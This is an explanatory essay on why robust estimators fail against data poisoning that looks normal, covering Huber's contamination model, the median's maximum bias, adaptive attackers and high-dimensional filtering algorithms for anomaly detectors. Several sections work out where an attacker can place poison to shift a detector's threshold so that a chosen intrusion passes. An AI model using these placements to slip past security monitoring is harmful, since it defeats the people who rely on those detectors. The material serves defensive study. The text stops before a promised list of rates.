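# Why robust estimators fail against poisoned data that looks normal

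## What does a robust estimator protect against?

Anomaly detection means finding unusual items in data, such as a fraudulent payment, a failing machine part, or a break-in on a computer network. An anomaly detector learns a model of normal data and flags whatever lies too far from it. Because it learns from a record of ordinary behaviour and doesn't need examples of past attacks, it can catch new kinds of intrusion. But an outsider who can write part of that record has some control over what the detector will later accept. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for adding data to a training set so that the learned model errs in the attacker's favour.

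Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are bad. It is a natural defence against poisoning, up to a point. But teachers usually explain it with examples where a few values lie far from the rest, and these give a poor idea of what its guarantees cover.

### A simple detector and how to poison it

The simplest detector has a centre, a spread and a threshold. For example, a program that monitors how much data a server sends each minute can use the average of last month's readings as the centre and their standard deviation σ as the spread. The standard deviation measures how far readings typically fall from the average. The program then flags any new reading more than 3σ from the centre. If honest readings follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of honest readings flagged, is 0.27%, or about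 one in 370.

With several measurements, the centre becomes a point in space and the threshold a radius. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) analysed a detector that classifies a point as normal if it lies within a fixed radius of the mean of the training data, and as anomalous otherwise. They offered it as an illustration simple enough to analyse exactly and did not claim that it matched the best detectors of the time.

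Normal behaviour drifts as traffic grows and staff change their hours, so a model fitted in January may flag half of what happens in December. The operator therefore refits the detector from time to time on a recent stretch of data, the training window. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that this updating gives an adversary a chance to influence how the detector's predictions change.

An attacker can poison a training set without breaking into it. If a detector learns from network traffic, the attacker only has to send traffic. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes outsiders who leave corrupted data on the web for scrapers to collect, and others who send it directly to whoever compiles the dataset. One example is an attack on SpamBayes, an e-mail filter that scores messages by the words in them. The attacker sends messages full of words from ordinary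 mail. Once these enter the training set labeled as spam, the filter starts to give ordinary mail a high spam score.

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems in three ways. An attack is causative if it works through the training data and exploratory if it only probes the finished system for gaps. It may be targeted at one particular point or seek any mistake at all. It violates the system's integrity if it gets intrusions accepted as normal, and its availability if it causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The SpamBayes attack just described is causative and aims at availability. The attacker who matters most for an anomaly detector makes a causative, targeted attack on integrity, so that one particular intrusion, which the detector flags today, passes as normal after retraining.

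### Mean, median and screening

In the simple detector, an attacker who can move the centre towards the intrusion moves the threshold with it. How far the centre moves depends on how the operator computes it.

The mean is the sum of the readings divided by their number, so each reading shifts it in proportion to how far that reading lies from the others. A single extreme enough reading can move the mean any distance. The median is the middle value when the readings are sorted. A reading affects it only by falling above or below the middle, so a reading of a million has no more effect than one slightly above the middle.

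A third and much older approach is to throw out suspicious readings and average the rest. When Anscombe wrote *Rejection of Outliers* (1960), people had been proposing criteria for doing this for about a hundred years. He suggested thinking of these criteria as insurance policies rather than significance tests. The version used here, 3σ screening, discards every training point more than 3σ from the centre and averages the rest. We assume for now that the operator knows the honest centre and σ well enough from earlier clean data to do this.

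To compare such estimators one needs a description of bad data. The standard one goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 proposed what is now the contamination model. The data come from the mixture

(1 − ε)·F + ε·H,

where F is the honest distribution, H is the contaminating distribution, and ε is the contamination share, the fraction of the training data that the attacker supplies. With ε = 5%, each data point has a 95% chance of coming from F and a 5% chance of coming from H.

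The best-known measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to work by Frank Hampel in 1968 and 1971. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, since in a large data set a vanishing share of bad points is enough. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data when a constant is added to every reading. Loh (2025) sets the proof as an exercise in *Short course on robust statistics*. The limit exists because once half the data are bad, there is no way to tell which half is good.

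A high breakdown point can give an operator too much confidence, because it rules out only unlimited errors. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) measure the share of observations someone must change to move an estimate by a chosen, finite amount. As that amount grows without limit, their measure becomes the classical one. The measure can also be applied to the contamination model, where the attacker adds points. For the median of normal data, a short calculation shows that the added points must make up about 7% of the data to move the median by 0.1σ, 28% to move it by 0.5σ, and 41% to move it by 1σ. Ke and Avella Medina call the classical notion "very pessimistic" because it considers only catastrophic errors. For someone running a detector, I think it is too optimistic, because an attacker who needs to move the threshold by only 0.1σ can do so with far less than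 50% contamination.

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) supplied a companion idea, the influence function. This is essentially the derivative of an estimator, the rate at which the estimate moves when a tiny share of data is added at a point x. For the mean of data centred on zero, that rate is x, which has no limit. For the median of standard normal data, it is 1.25 for every x above the centre and −1.25 for every x below it.

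### Gross errors need not be gross

The contamination in this model need not be extreme, although statisticians often call it "gross errors", which suggests a misplaced decimal point or a broken sensor. In Loh's statement of the model, H can be any distribution. It may put all its weight at 100σ or at 2.9σ, or it may be a bell curve centered slightly to the right of the clean data's. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, likewise describes H as "an arbitrary outlier distribution".

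The terms "inlier" and "outlier" are easy to misread because they can describe either a point's source or its position. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses "inlier" for a point from the honest distribution and "outlier" for any other point, regardless of position, so a poisoned point at the centre of the data is an outlier. In this report, an inlier is a data point that lies where honest data commonly lies, regardless of its source, so poisoned data can consist entirely of inliers.

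From the start, Huber aimed to protect against more than stray values. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the 1964 paper with the first general mathematical definitions of the "approximate validity of a parametric model", or what it means for an assumed distribution to be nearly right. A short calculation in Loh's notes shows that, for any value t, the share of data below t differs by at most ε between the contaminated distribution and the honest one, whatever H is. So the model covers a whole neighbourhood of distributions around the honest one, and those that produce a few wild values are only one kind.

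The theory therefore covers poison that looks normal, because a bound that holds for every H also holds when the poison consists of inliers. The model does fix the share ε, and it assumes that someone computes one estimate from one batch of data. It also restricts the attacker a little. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that Huber's adversary can only add points and chooses H without seeing the honest sample. They work with a stronger adversary, who inspects the sample and replaces up to a fraction ε of it with anything. Adding points is the more natural assumption for an outsider who sends traffic to a monitored network.

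### The same 5%, far out and close in

Suppose the honest data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker supplies 5% of a very large training set and puts all of those points at a single value above 0. The true centre is 0, so an estimator's error is the value it returns.

| Position of the poison | Mean | 3σ-screened mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.05σ | 0.05σ | 0.066σ |
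| just under 3σ | 0.15σ | 0.15σ | 0.066σ |
| just over 3σ | 0.15σ | 0 | 0.066σ |
| 100σ | 5σ | 0 | 0.066σ |

The column for the mean is just 5% of the distance. The median's column comes from a formula in Loh's notes. The worst that H can do to a median is to put all its weight on one side. The median of the mixture is then the point b at which the honest data alone supply half of the total weight:

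(1 − ε)·Φ(b) = 1/2, so b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

where Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below b. For ε = 5% the fraction is 0.526, and b is 0.066. The position of the poison has dropped out of the formula, which is why the column does not change.

A textbook demonstration would show only the bottom row, where the mean does very badly, the median does well, and screening has zero error. When the poison is just under 3σ, the screening rule does no better than the plain mean, and its error is more than twice the median's. Poisoned inliers therefore harm the screening rule more than outliers do, and a test with only outliers will measure zero error, far from the rule's worst case.

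Against poison at 1σ, the mean has a smaller error than the median, and this remains true until the poison sits about 1.3σ out. The median's advantage is that 5% contamination can't move it by more than 0.066σ, wherever the poison is placed.

These shifts matter because they change which readings the detector accepts. If the centre moves to 5σ, the detector accepts readings between 2σ and 8σ and flags about 98% of the honest data. The operator will notice within minutes, so this attack is useful only for making the system unusable. If the centre moves to 0.15σ, the detector accepts readings from −2.85σ to 3.15σ. The false-alarm rate rises from 0.27% to 0.30%, which hardly anyone would notice, and an intrusion at 3.1σ now passes. With the median as the centre, the upper limit is only 3.066σ and the detector still flags that intrusion, so the robust estimator works in this single round.

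The screening rule looked better than it is because we assumed the operator knows σ in advance. Loh warns that outliers can be hard to recognise without first having a robust estimate, and that several of them may "mask" one another. Suppose the operator computes both the centre and σ from the poisoned data, and an attacker puts half of the 5% at 1000σ and half at 400σ. The poison inflates the computed standard deviation to about 167σ, which puts the cutoff near 535σ. The rule then removes the points at 1000σ but keeps those at 400σ, which move the screened mean by about 10σ. A second pass of screening would remove the rest. Repeated passes do not help against inliers, though, because these widen the computed spread just enough to stay inside the cutoff. Poison at 4.2σ now survives and moves the screened mean by 0.21σ.

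### What stray points leave out

A deliberate attacker can do much more than add a few wild values. The most obvious tactic is to make the poison blend in. In the example, all the poison sat at one point, so a histogram would show a spike. The attacker could instead spread the same 5% along a smooth curve that merges with the right-hand side of the honest data. No estimator can remove all of the resulting shift, because the mixture can exactly match what a slightly different honest source would have produced.

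The attacker can also push the estimate in one chosen direction. Accidental errors often fall on both sides, and part of the classical theory relies on this. Huber's most famous result concerns an estimator between the mean and the median that treats small deviations as the mean does and limits the influence of large ones. It has the smallest worst-case variance in its class, but Loh stresses that the derivation relies heavily on symmetric contamination. Under symmetry, bad data make an estimate noisier without changing the value it converges to. If the bad 5% splits evenly between 100σ and −100σ, the mean of 10,000 readings has a typical error of about 0.22σ, which drops to 0.02σ with a million readings. If all of it sits at 100σ, the error is about 5σ at both sample sizes, because more data reduces noise but not a shift in one direction.

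The contamination model covers one batch, but an operator who retrains every week processes a sequence of them, and each new centre becomes the starting point for the attacker's next attempt. After the first round in the example, the threshold is 3.15σ instead of 3σ. If the operator screens next week's data with the new detector, it will accept poison at 3.1σ, which the old detector would have rejected. Whether such steps add up or die out depends on the retraining rule, which a single-batch bound does not take into account. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual attacks on a continuously trained system "may be difficult to detect". An operator who compares each week's model with the last would see a change of a fraction of a σ, well within what an ordinary change in traffic could produce.

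## How far can normal-looking poison move an estimate in one round?

An attacker who supplies 5% of an otherwise normally distributed training set can move its median by at most 0.066σ. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error on such data, even one that tries to detect and remove the poison, because two normal distributions with different centres can produce exactly the same data when each is poisoned in its own way.

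### Two honest sources behind one data set

Suppose a server's traffic readings take only three values. In the training set, 90% of them are 100, 5% are 80 and 5% are 120. The operator knows that an attacker supplied 5% of the data, all at one value, but not which value. If the attacker sent the 120s, the honest readings are the 100s and 80s, with a mean of 98.95. If the attacker sent the 80s, the honest mean is 101.05. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and collecting more data would not help choose between them. The safest estimate is 100, which is off by 1.05 either way.

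The same reasoning works for any two candidate honest distributions P and Q. The attacker can make them look alike if there are contaminating distributions H and H′ for which

(1 − ε)·P + ε·H = (1 − ε)·Q + ε·H′,

or, after moving terms,

(1 − ε)·(P − Q) = ε·(H′ − H).

This limits how different P and Q can be. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Take the event where P exceeds Q by the most. There the left side equals (1 − ε) times the total variation distance. The right side cannot exceed ε, since H′ gives the event a probability of at most 1 and H gives it at least 0. So the attacker can match the two data sets only if

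TV(P, Q) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

Whenever this holds, the attacker can give the poisoned data the same distribution whether the honest data follow P or Q. If the honest data follow P, the attacker adds points where Q has the higher density, until the combined density at every point is (1 − ε) times the higher of the two. If the honest data follow Q, the attacker adds points where P is higher and reaches the same combined density. This uses the whole share ε when the distance is exactly ε/(1 − ε). When the distance is smaller, the attacker can put the leftover points in the same place in both cases.

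An estimator uses only the data, so it returns the same value whichever source was honest. If the two centres are δ apart, that value is at least δ/2 from one of them. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this argument to derive a general lower bound in terms of the "modulus of continuity", here the largest gap between two parameters whose distributions lie within ε/(1 − ε) of each other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) traces the concept to Donoho and Liu in the early 1990s.

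### The median already reaches the limit

Now let the honest data come from either N(0,1) or N(δ,1), the normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres 0 and δ. The two bell curves cross at δ/2, and the event where they differ most is a reading above that point. N(δ,1) gives it probability Φ(δ/2) and N(0,1) gives it 1 − Φ(δ/2), so the total variation distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

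δ/2 = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

With ε = 5%, the attacker can hide a total variation distance of 0.0526. The centres can then be 0.132σ apart, and the unavoidable error is half that, 0.066σ. The same formula gave the median's worst error, which statisticians call its maximum bias. An estimator's maximum bias is the largest error that a given share of contamination can cause, however much data there is.

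In 1964, Huber proved that the median has the smallest maximum bias among translation-equivariant estimators, those that shift along with the data (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001, *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*). Without that restriction, a rule that ignores the data and always answers 0 would have no error whenever the true centre was 0. Loh's version of the proof (2023, *Robust statistics*) uses two contaminated distributions in which the honest data are centred at 0. The two have the same shape, but when ε = 5%, one is centred at +0.066σ and the other at −0.066σ. A translation-equivariant estimator has to give answers 0.132σ apart for them, so at least one answer is 0.066σ or more from the true centre.

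The table shows how the limit grows with the contamination share. The last column shows the mean after 3σ screening, assuming that the honest data's centre and σ are known in advance and that all the poison lies just under the cutoff.

| ε | Largest hidden distance, ε/(1 − ε) | Gap between centres, δ | Unavoidable error = median's maximum bias | 3σ-screened mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.025σ | 0.013σ | 0.03σ |
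| 5% | 0.053 | 0.132σ | 0.066σ | 0.15σ |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.279σ | 0.140σ | 0.30σ |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.637σ | 0.319σ | 0.60σ |
| 40% | 0.667 | 1.935σ | 0.967σ | 1.20σ |

When the poisoned share ε is small, the unavoidable error is about 1.25ε, in units of σ. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) expresses the same limit as a total variation distance. It proves that slightly more than ε/2 is the smallest distance from the true normal curve that any estimator can guarantee, however long it takes to compute. At larger shares the error grows faster than ε, reaching about 2.4ε at 40%. It grows without limit as ε approaches 50%, but is still only about 2.1σ at 49%.

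### More data do not help

On clean data, the typical random error of a median is about 1.25σ/√n for n readings, so it halves each time the data set quadruples. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes the median's error on poisoned data as this usual term plus a "cost of contamination" that is proportional to the contaminated share and doesn't depend on n. When 5% of the readings are poisoned, the two terms are equal at about 360 readings. A program that takes one reading a minute collects that many in six hours, and after that the poison adds more error than chance does.

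Fraiman and colleagues simulated how contamination at 4σ affects confidence intervals. They drew 10,000 samples for each combination of sample size and contamination share, and for each sample computed a robust estimate of the centre (Huber's compromise between mean and median) and a standard 95% confidence interval around it. With 10% contamination, 91% of the intervals contained the true centre at 20 readings, but only 39% did at 200. With 20% contamination and 200 readings, none did. The intervals became shorter with more data, as they should, but they were centred near the wrong value.

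Large contamination shares also increase the random error. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) derives a lower bound in which N readings with k corrupted ones count as N − 2k clean ones, so 10,000 readings with 40% contamination count as 2,000. The median remains a good choice at these shares. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) extends the proof that the median's error shrinks at the best possible rate to cover contamination shares between 20% and 50%.

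### What the worst poison looks like

The construction also shows the attacker where to put the poison. If the honest data follow N(0,1) and the attacker wants them to pass for poisoned data from N(δ,1), the poison needs a density proportional to

φ(x − δ) − φ(x) for x above δ/2, and 0 below,

where φ is the density of N(0,1). For small δ the difference is close to δ·x·φ(x), because the bell curve has slope −x·φ(x). So the density of the poison is proportional to x times the normal density, for x above 0. It starts at zero at the centre, peaks at 1σ and then falls away. The share of it beyond a distance of t standard deviations is e^(−t²/2), which is 14% beyond 2σ and 1.1% beyond 3σ.

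At ε = 5%, the exact share of the poison above 3σ is 1.4%, so nearly all of it consists of inliers. In a training set of 10,000 readings, about seven of the attacker's 500 would lie above 3σ, alongside about 13 honest ones.

This poison is the worst because it defeats all translation-equivariant estimators at once, although other kinds do more damage to particular estimators, as points just under 3σ do to the screened mean. The contaminated data are symmetric around 0.066σ, so the mean and the median both return 0.066σ. Discarding everything beyond 3σ only lowers the mean's error to 0.064σ.

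Tests on single points fail because most of the readings at every plausible position are honest. The chance that a reading at x is poison is 1 − φ(x)/φ(x − δ). At ε = 5%, this is 12% at 1σ, 23% at 2σ and 32% at 3σ, and it doesn't reach 50% until 5.3σ. A training set of a million readings would usually contain nothing that far out, so an operator who discarded only points that were more likely poisoned than honest would usually discard nothing. A much stricter rule would discard too much honest data. For example, a cutoff at 1.18σ on both sides would remove about half of the poison, along with 24% of the honest data.

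These percentages also assume that the honest centre is 0. An operator who believed it was 0.132σ would get the mirror-image percentages and suspect readings on the left instead. To apply the test correctly, the operator must already know the centre, which is what the estimate was meant to find.

The contaminated curve is about 5% lower at its centre than a normal curve, and a standard goodness-of-fit test on all the readings together would detect this if there were some tens of thousands of them. The test would show the operator that the data are not exactly normal, which is true of most real data, but not in which direction the attacker had pushed them.

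Outside information, such as trusted records that locate the honest centre to within 0.01σ, can let the operator rule out one of the two explanations. But the operator retrains because the centre may have moved since those records were made, and a genuine change in normal behaviour can produce the same data as an attack.

### Honest data that are not normal

The figure of 0.066σ depends on the operator knowing that honest data follow a normal distribution, which is a strong assumption for server traffic. Diakonikolas and Kane give the limits under weaker assumptions. If the operator knows only that the tails of the honest data are at least as light as those of a normal distribution, the unavoidable error is on the order of ε·√(log(1/ε)). If the operator knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, the unavoidable error is on the order of √ε·σ, which is much larger than ε·σ when ε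 is small.

For the server with three traffic values, the honest readings have a standard deviation of about 4.5, whichever ones they are, so the unavoidable error of 1.05 is 0.24σ, more than three times the figure for normal data. The poison sits 4.5σ from 100, so a 3σ rule with known σ would remove it, along with the roughly 5% of honest readings that are equally far out. The mean of the remaining readings would be 100, which is still wrong.

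The median needs assumptions as well. Loh states that it is optimal for symmetric distributions with a single peak, and its error is small only if a lot of the data lie close to the centre. If 52% of a server's readings are at a night-time level and 48% are at a much higher daytime level, the median is the night-time level. An attacker can then supply 5% of the data, all at the daytime level so that each reading looks normal. The night-time readings now make up only 49.4% of the total, and the median jumps to the daytime level.

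### An attacker who sees the data first

Computer scientists call Huber's attacker oblivious because it can't see the honest sample. An adaptive attacker sees the sample before choosing the poison. Someone who can watch network traffic is closer to an adaptive attacker, so it matters whether the limits above still hold against one.

An attacker who can't see the sample can push the median in a chosen direction almost exactly as far as one who can. To push it up as far as possible, the attacker puts every added point above it, which requires knowing only roughly where the middle of the sample is. With 5% poison, the median moves to the honest sample's 52.6th percentile. Seeing the data helps only an attacker who doesn't care about the direction, since they can push whichever way chance has already moved the sample. With 10,000 readings, this adds about 0.01σ to the error on average.

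Some estimators are much more fragile. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a procedure that counts the ones in a long series of coin flips and accepts if the count is divisible by 100. An oblivious attacker can hardly change how often it accepts, but an adaptive attacker who knows the count can force either answer with at most 99 extra ones, a tiny share of a long series.

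Running the procedure on a random subsample fixes this example, because the attacker can't know what the count will be there. Blanc and colleagues prove that when the attacker can only add points, any algorithm that withstands an oblivious attacker can be made to withstand an adaptive one about as well by collecting more data and using a random part of it. "Statistical query" algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, don't need the subsampling. The median can be found this way, by repeatedly estimating what share of the readings lies below a given value.

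Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extend the result to every type of corruption, including deleting and replacing honest points. They conclude that keeping a data set private doesn't make it much more robust than publishing it. Their result also covers an attacker who sees each reading as it arrives but not the later ones, much like someone sending traffic to a live network.

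The theorem has limited practical use because the larger sample it requires grows with the fourth power of the original size. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 readings, the guarantee applies only from around a trillion. Some increase is unavoidable in general. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many different values a source produces. If there are m possible values, an adaptive attacker who deletes points raises the necessary sample from roughly √m to roughly m.

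Adaptivity also makes a difference in some problems. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious attacker adds points, but cannot estimate at any sample size when the attacker is adaptive. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's result, because their sample size grows with the number of possible data values and the construction has infinitely many. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived".

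*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) gives a less artificial case. Estimating the centre of normal data takes about as many data points against an adaptive attacker as against an oblivious one. Testing whether the centre has moved can take more against the adaptive attacker, but only when each data point has many measurements.

For a single measurement, the attacker's ability to change the honest data matters more than their ability to see it. An attacker who can replace a fraction ε = 5% of the readings, instead of only adding to them, can make two honest sources indistinguishable up to a total variation distance of 2ε, because each source needs to move only halfway. The unavoidable error becomes Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), or 0.126σ, almost twice the error from adding points. An outsider who can also block or delay other people's traffic gains some of this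 extra power.

Blanc and colleagues point out that "adaptive" means something different in online settings, where the attacker responds to what the algorithm did earlier. An attacker can do this once a detector retrains on new traffic.

### What one round does to the threshold

The attacker can move the detector's estimate of spread as well as its centre. The robust counterpart of the standard deviation is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from their median. Dividing it by 0.674 makes it equal σ for clean normal data. Diakonikolas and colleagues list the median and this scaled deviation as the standard robust pair for one measurement.

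If 5% of the data is poison placed anywhere above about 0.8σ, the median rises by 0.066σ and the estimated spread rises by 6.5%. The detector sets its threshold three spreads from the centre, so any error in the spread shifts the threshold by three times as much. The upper threshold moves from 3σ to 3.26σ, about four times as far as it would if the operator knew σ, and an intrusion at 3.2σ now goes undetected. False alarms fall from 0.27% to 0.14% of honest readings, which is unlikely to make anyone suspicious.

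No other placement of the 5% can push this threshold beyond 3.26σ, so an intrusion at 4σ still sets off the alarm. With 1% poison the threshold reaches 3.05σ, and with 0.1% it reaches 3.005σ. A different estimator of the spread might reduce these figures, but the estimate of the centre can still be off by about 1.25ε, so any amount of poison gives the attacker some gain.

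## Why do many measurements help the attacker?

The limit of 0.066σ applies to a detector with one measurement. A network monitor usually records many at once, such as packet counts, connection times and the number of ports in use. An attacker can shift all of them together, keeping each shift small enough to look normal while the combined effect is large.

### Small shifts that add up

Suppose the detector records 10,000 independent measurements, and honest readings of each follow N(0,1). A data point is then a list of 10,000 numbers, and its distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of their squares. For an honest point, the squares average about 1, so the distance is about √10,000 = 100, and almost always between 98 and 102.

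Suppose each training example has 10,000 measurements, and an attacker who supplies 5% of the training set places every poison point 1σ above the centre in each one. About a third of honest readings lie farther out than that, and the point's total distance from the centre, 100σ, is typical of honest points. Checks on single measurements and on distance therefore find nothing odd. But the poison moves the mean by 0.05σ in every measurement, which adds up to a shift of 0.05σ × √10,000 = 5σ. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each measurement separately, moves by 0.066σ in each and by 6.6σ in total.

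| Number of measurements, d | Shift of the mean | Shift of the coordinate-wise median | Error that no estimator can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05σ | 0.066σ | 0.066σ |
| 100 | 0.5σ | 0.66σ | 0.066σ |
| 10,000 | 5σ | 6.6σ | 0.066σ |

The last column stays the same because two normal distributions whose centres are 0.132σ apart overlap by the same amount in any number of dimensions. The other columns grow with √d.

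Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found that the obvious remedies all lose this factor of √d or have no guarantee. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, is off by about 5.3σ in the example. Another remedy is to discard points that lie too far out. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) gives a simple version that removes every point farther than 2√d from the origin and averages the rest. Here the cutoff would be 200, so an attacker could place the poisoned points at (1.99, 1.99, ..., 1.99) and move the mean by almost 10σ. A cutoff of 102 would still keep (1, 1, ..., 1), and one just below 100 would discard about half of the honest data.

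With one measurement, a shift of 5σ made the detector flag 98% of honest data, so the operator would quickly notice. With 10,000 measurements, the operator may not notice the same shift. Suppose the detector flags points more than about 102σ from its centre, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. After the shift, honest points lie on average √(100² + 5²) = 100.12σ from the learned centre, and the false-alarm rate rises only to about 0.46%. The shift also lets otherwise ordinary activity move about 25σ from the true centre towards the poison before the detector usually flags it, up from about 20σ.

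### Finding the right direction

A simple way to expose this poison is to add up all 10,000 measurements of a point and divide by 100. The result for an honest point follows N(0,1), because the independent deviations mostly cancel, while the result for the poison is 10,000/100 = 100, which is 100σ from the centre.

A weighted sum of this kind, with weights whose squares add up to 1, corresponds to a direction in the space of measurements. Here all the weights are 1/100, and the direction is the diagonal. The operator doesn't know in advance to look along the diagonal, and guessing won't help, because along a randomly chosen direction the point (1, 1, ..., 1) typically lies about 1σ from the centre, like any honest point.

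The attacker can also avoid using identical poison points, which are easy to spot. Each measurement of a poison point can be 0.1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.995. These points have the usual length of about 100. The distances between them average 140.7, against 141.4 for honest points, and distances between honest points vary by about 1, so comparing pairs of points reveals nothing unusual either. The poison still moves the mean by 0.5σ, more than seven times the unavoidable error, and it lies 10σ from the honest mean along the diagonal.

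An operator with unlimited computing power could take the median along every direction. With 5% poison and normal honest data, each median is within 0.066σ of the true centre's position along its direction. The operator could then choose any point that agrees with all the medians to within 0.066σ. The true centre is one such point, and no two such points are more than 0.132σ apart, so the error is at most 0.132σ however many measurements there are.

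The Tukey median, a classical estimator, also depends on checking the data along every direction. Computing it is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect to find a fast algorithm. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a procedure that checks a finite grid of directions, but its running time grows like 2^d, where d is the number of measurements. For 10,000 measurements, 2^d has 3,011 digits. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) reports the same trade-off between accuracy and speed for averages that discard extreme values. The version with the best possible error has no known implementation whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The fast versions treat each measurement separately, and their errors grow with the number of measurements.

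### Why a group shift leaves extra variance

The operator doesn't have to identify every poison point. If the attacker scatters poison in random directions, its effects on the mean largely cancel. In a training set of a million points, 50,000 poison points of length 100σ in random directions move the mean by only about 0.02σ. To move it substantially, the attacker has to put many poison points on the same side, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy" of outliers.

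A conspiracy must leave a trace in the variance. Suppose a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ along some direction. Those points must then lie an average of δ/ε from the true centre along that direction. The average of their squared distances is at least (δ/ε)², and since they make up a share ε of the data, they add at least

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. Honest data have a variance of 1 in every direction. For the poison at (1, 1, ..., 1), δ = 5σ and the addition is 500. For the scattered version, δ = 0.5σ and the addition is 5. The attacker can hide from a check on each point, but a large shift always produces a direction with far too much spread.

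A computer can find the direction of largest variance without trying directions one by one. The covariance matrix is a table of how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. Its top eigenvector is that direction, and standard linear algebra finds it quickly.

### The filter, step by step

Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called a filter, which assumes that honest data are normal with a variance of 1 in every direction. It first discards points that lie extremely far from the others, then works as follows.

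1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining data.
2. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is no more than a constant times ε·log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Look for a cutoff beyond which there are more than four times as many points as honest data could account for. The cutoff includes an allowance for the error in the mean itself.
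5. Remove every point beyond the cutoff and go back to the first step.

When the variance is too large, such a cutoff provably always exists. Each pass may remove some honest points, but it removes more poison than honest data, so the data set gets cleaner.

For the poison at (1, 1, ..., 1), the filter's first pass finds a variance of about 476 along the diagonal. The poison has moved the mean 5σ in that direction, so honest points lie about 5σ from the mean and the poison lies 95σ from it. A cutoff of 18σ satisfies the rule and removes all of the poison and none of the honest data. On the second pass, the variance is normal and the filter returns the mean of the remaining points. For the scattered version, the variance is 5.75 and a cutoff of 4.8σ works. In a training set of four million points, that cutoff removes essentially all 200,000 poison points and a few dozen honest ones.

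The filter has to run repeatedly because the direction of largest variance may be a decoy. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) points out that an attacker can put a tenth of the poison far out on both sides of the centre along one direction. These points cancel in the mean but create a huge variance, while the rest of the poison shifts the mean along a perpendicular direction. The filter removes the decoys first and finds the real shift on a later pass.

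Lai and colleagues independently reached a similar result but dealt with the decoys differently. Their algorithm first limits the influence of extreme points and then ranks the directions by variance. It uses the ordinary mean in the half with the least variance, because poison can't have moved the mean much there. It then repeats the procedure on the other half until only one direction is left, where it takes the median. They report that a 500-dimensional problem with 5,000 data points took a couple of seconds on a laptop.

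### What the guarantee says and what it needs

For normal data with known covariance, the filter's error is at most a constant times ε·√log(1/ε), however many measurements there are. At ε = 5% this expression is 0.087σ, while ε√d is 5σ for 10,000 measurements. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but even a constant of 10 would limit the error to 0.87σ. For the same kind of data, the algorithm of Lai and colleagues has an error of order ε·√log d, which grows very slowly with the number of measurements.

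The guarantee also requires on the order of d/ε² points, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 measurements and 5% poison this is four million points, which would take more than seven years to collect at one a minute. Anderson (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested robust methods on far fewer. Several still beat the ordinary mean, but only after changes to the steps that prune outliers. With those changes they typically did about as well as the mean of the honest points alone. These results are encouraging for the kinds of poison tested, but they don't cover every attack as a theorem does.

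The filter also requires an accurate estimate of how much honest data vary in each direction, and real measurements are rarely independent. Suppose honest traffic rises and falls with the working day, giving every pair of the 10,000 measurements a correlation of 0.05. The variance along the diagonal is then 1 + 9,999 × 0.05, or about 501, which is slightly more than the attack produced. A filter set for a variance of 1 would remove honest points from busy and quiet hours. An operator who accepted 501 as normal would need something other than the variance to detect the attack.

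Diakonikolas and colleagues give a version for normal data with unknown covariance. It first subtracts data points from one another in pairs, which cancels the unknown centre and leaves only the spread. It estimates the covariance robustly from these differences, using the fact that the variance of normal data determines its average fourth power. It then rescales the data and estimates the mean. This requires a sample on the order of d²/ε², or 40 billion points in the example.

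The guarantee weakens when the honest data has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The rates below, from Diakonikolas and Kane, leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Efficient algorithms can reach all of them.

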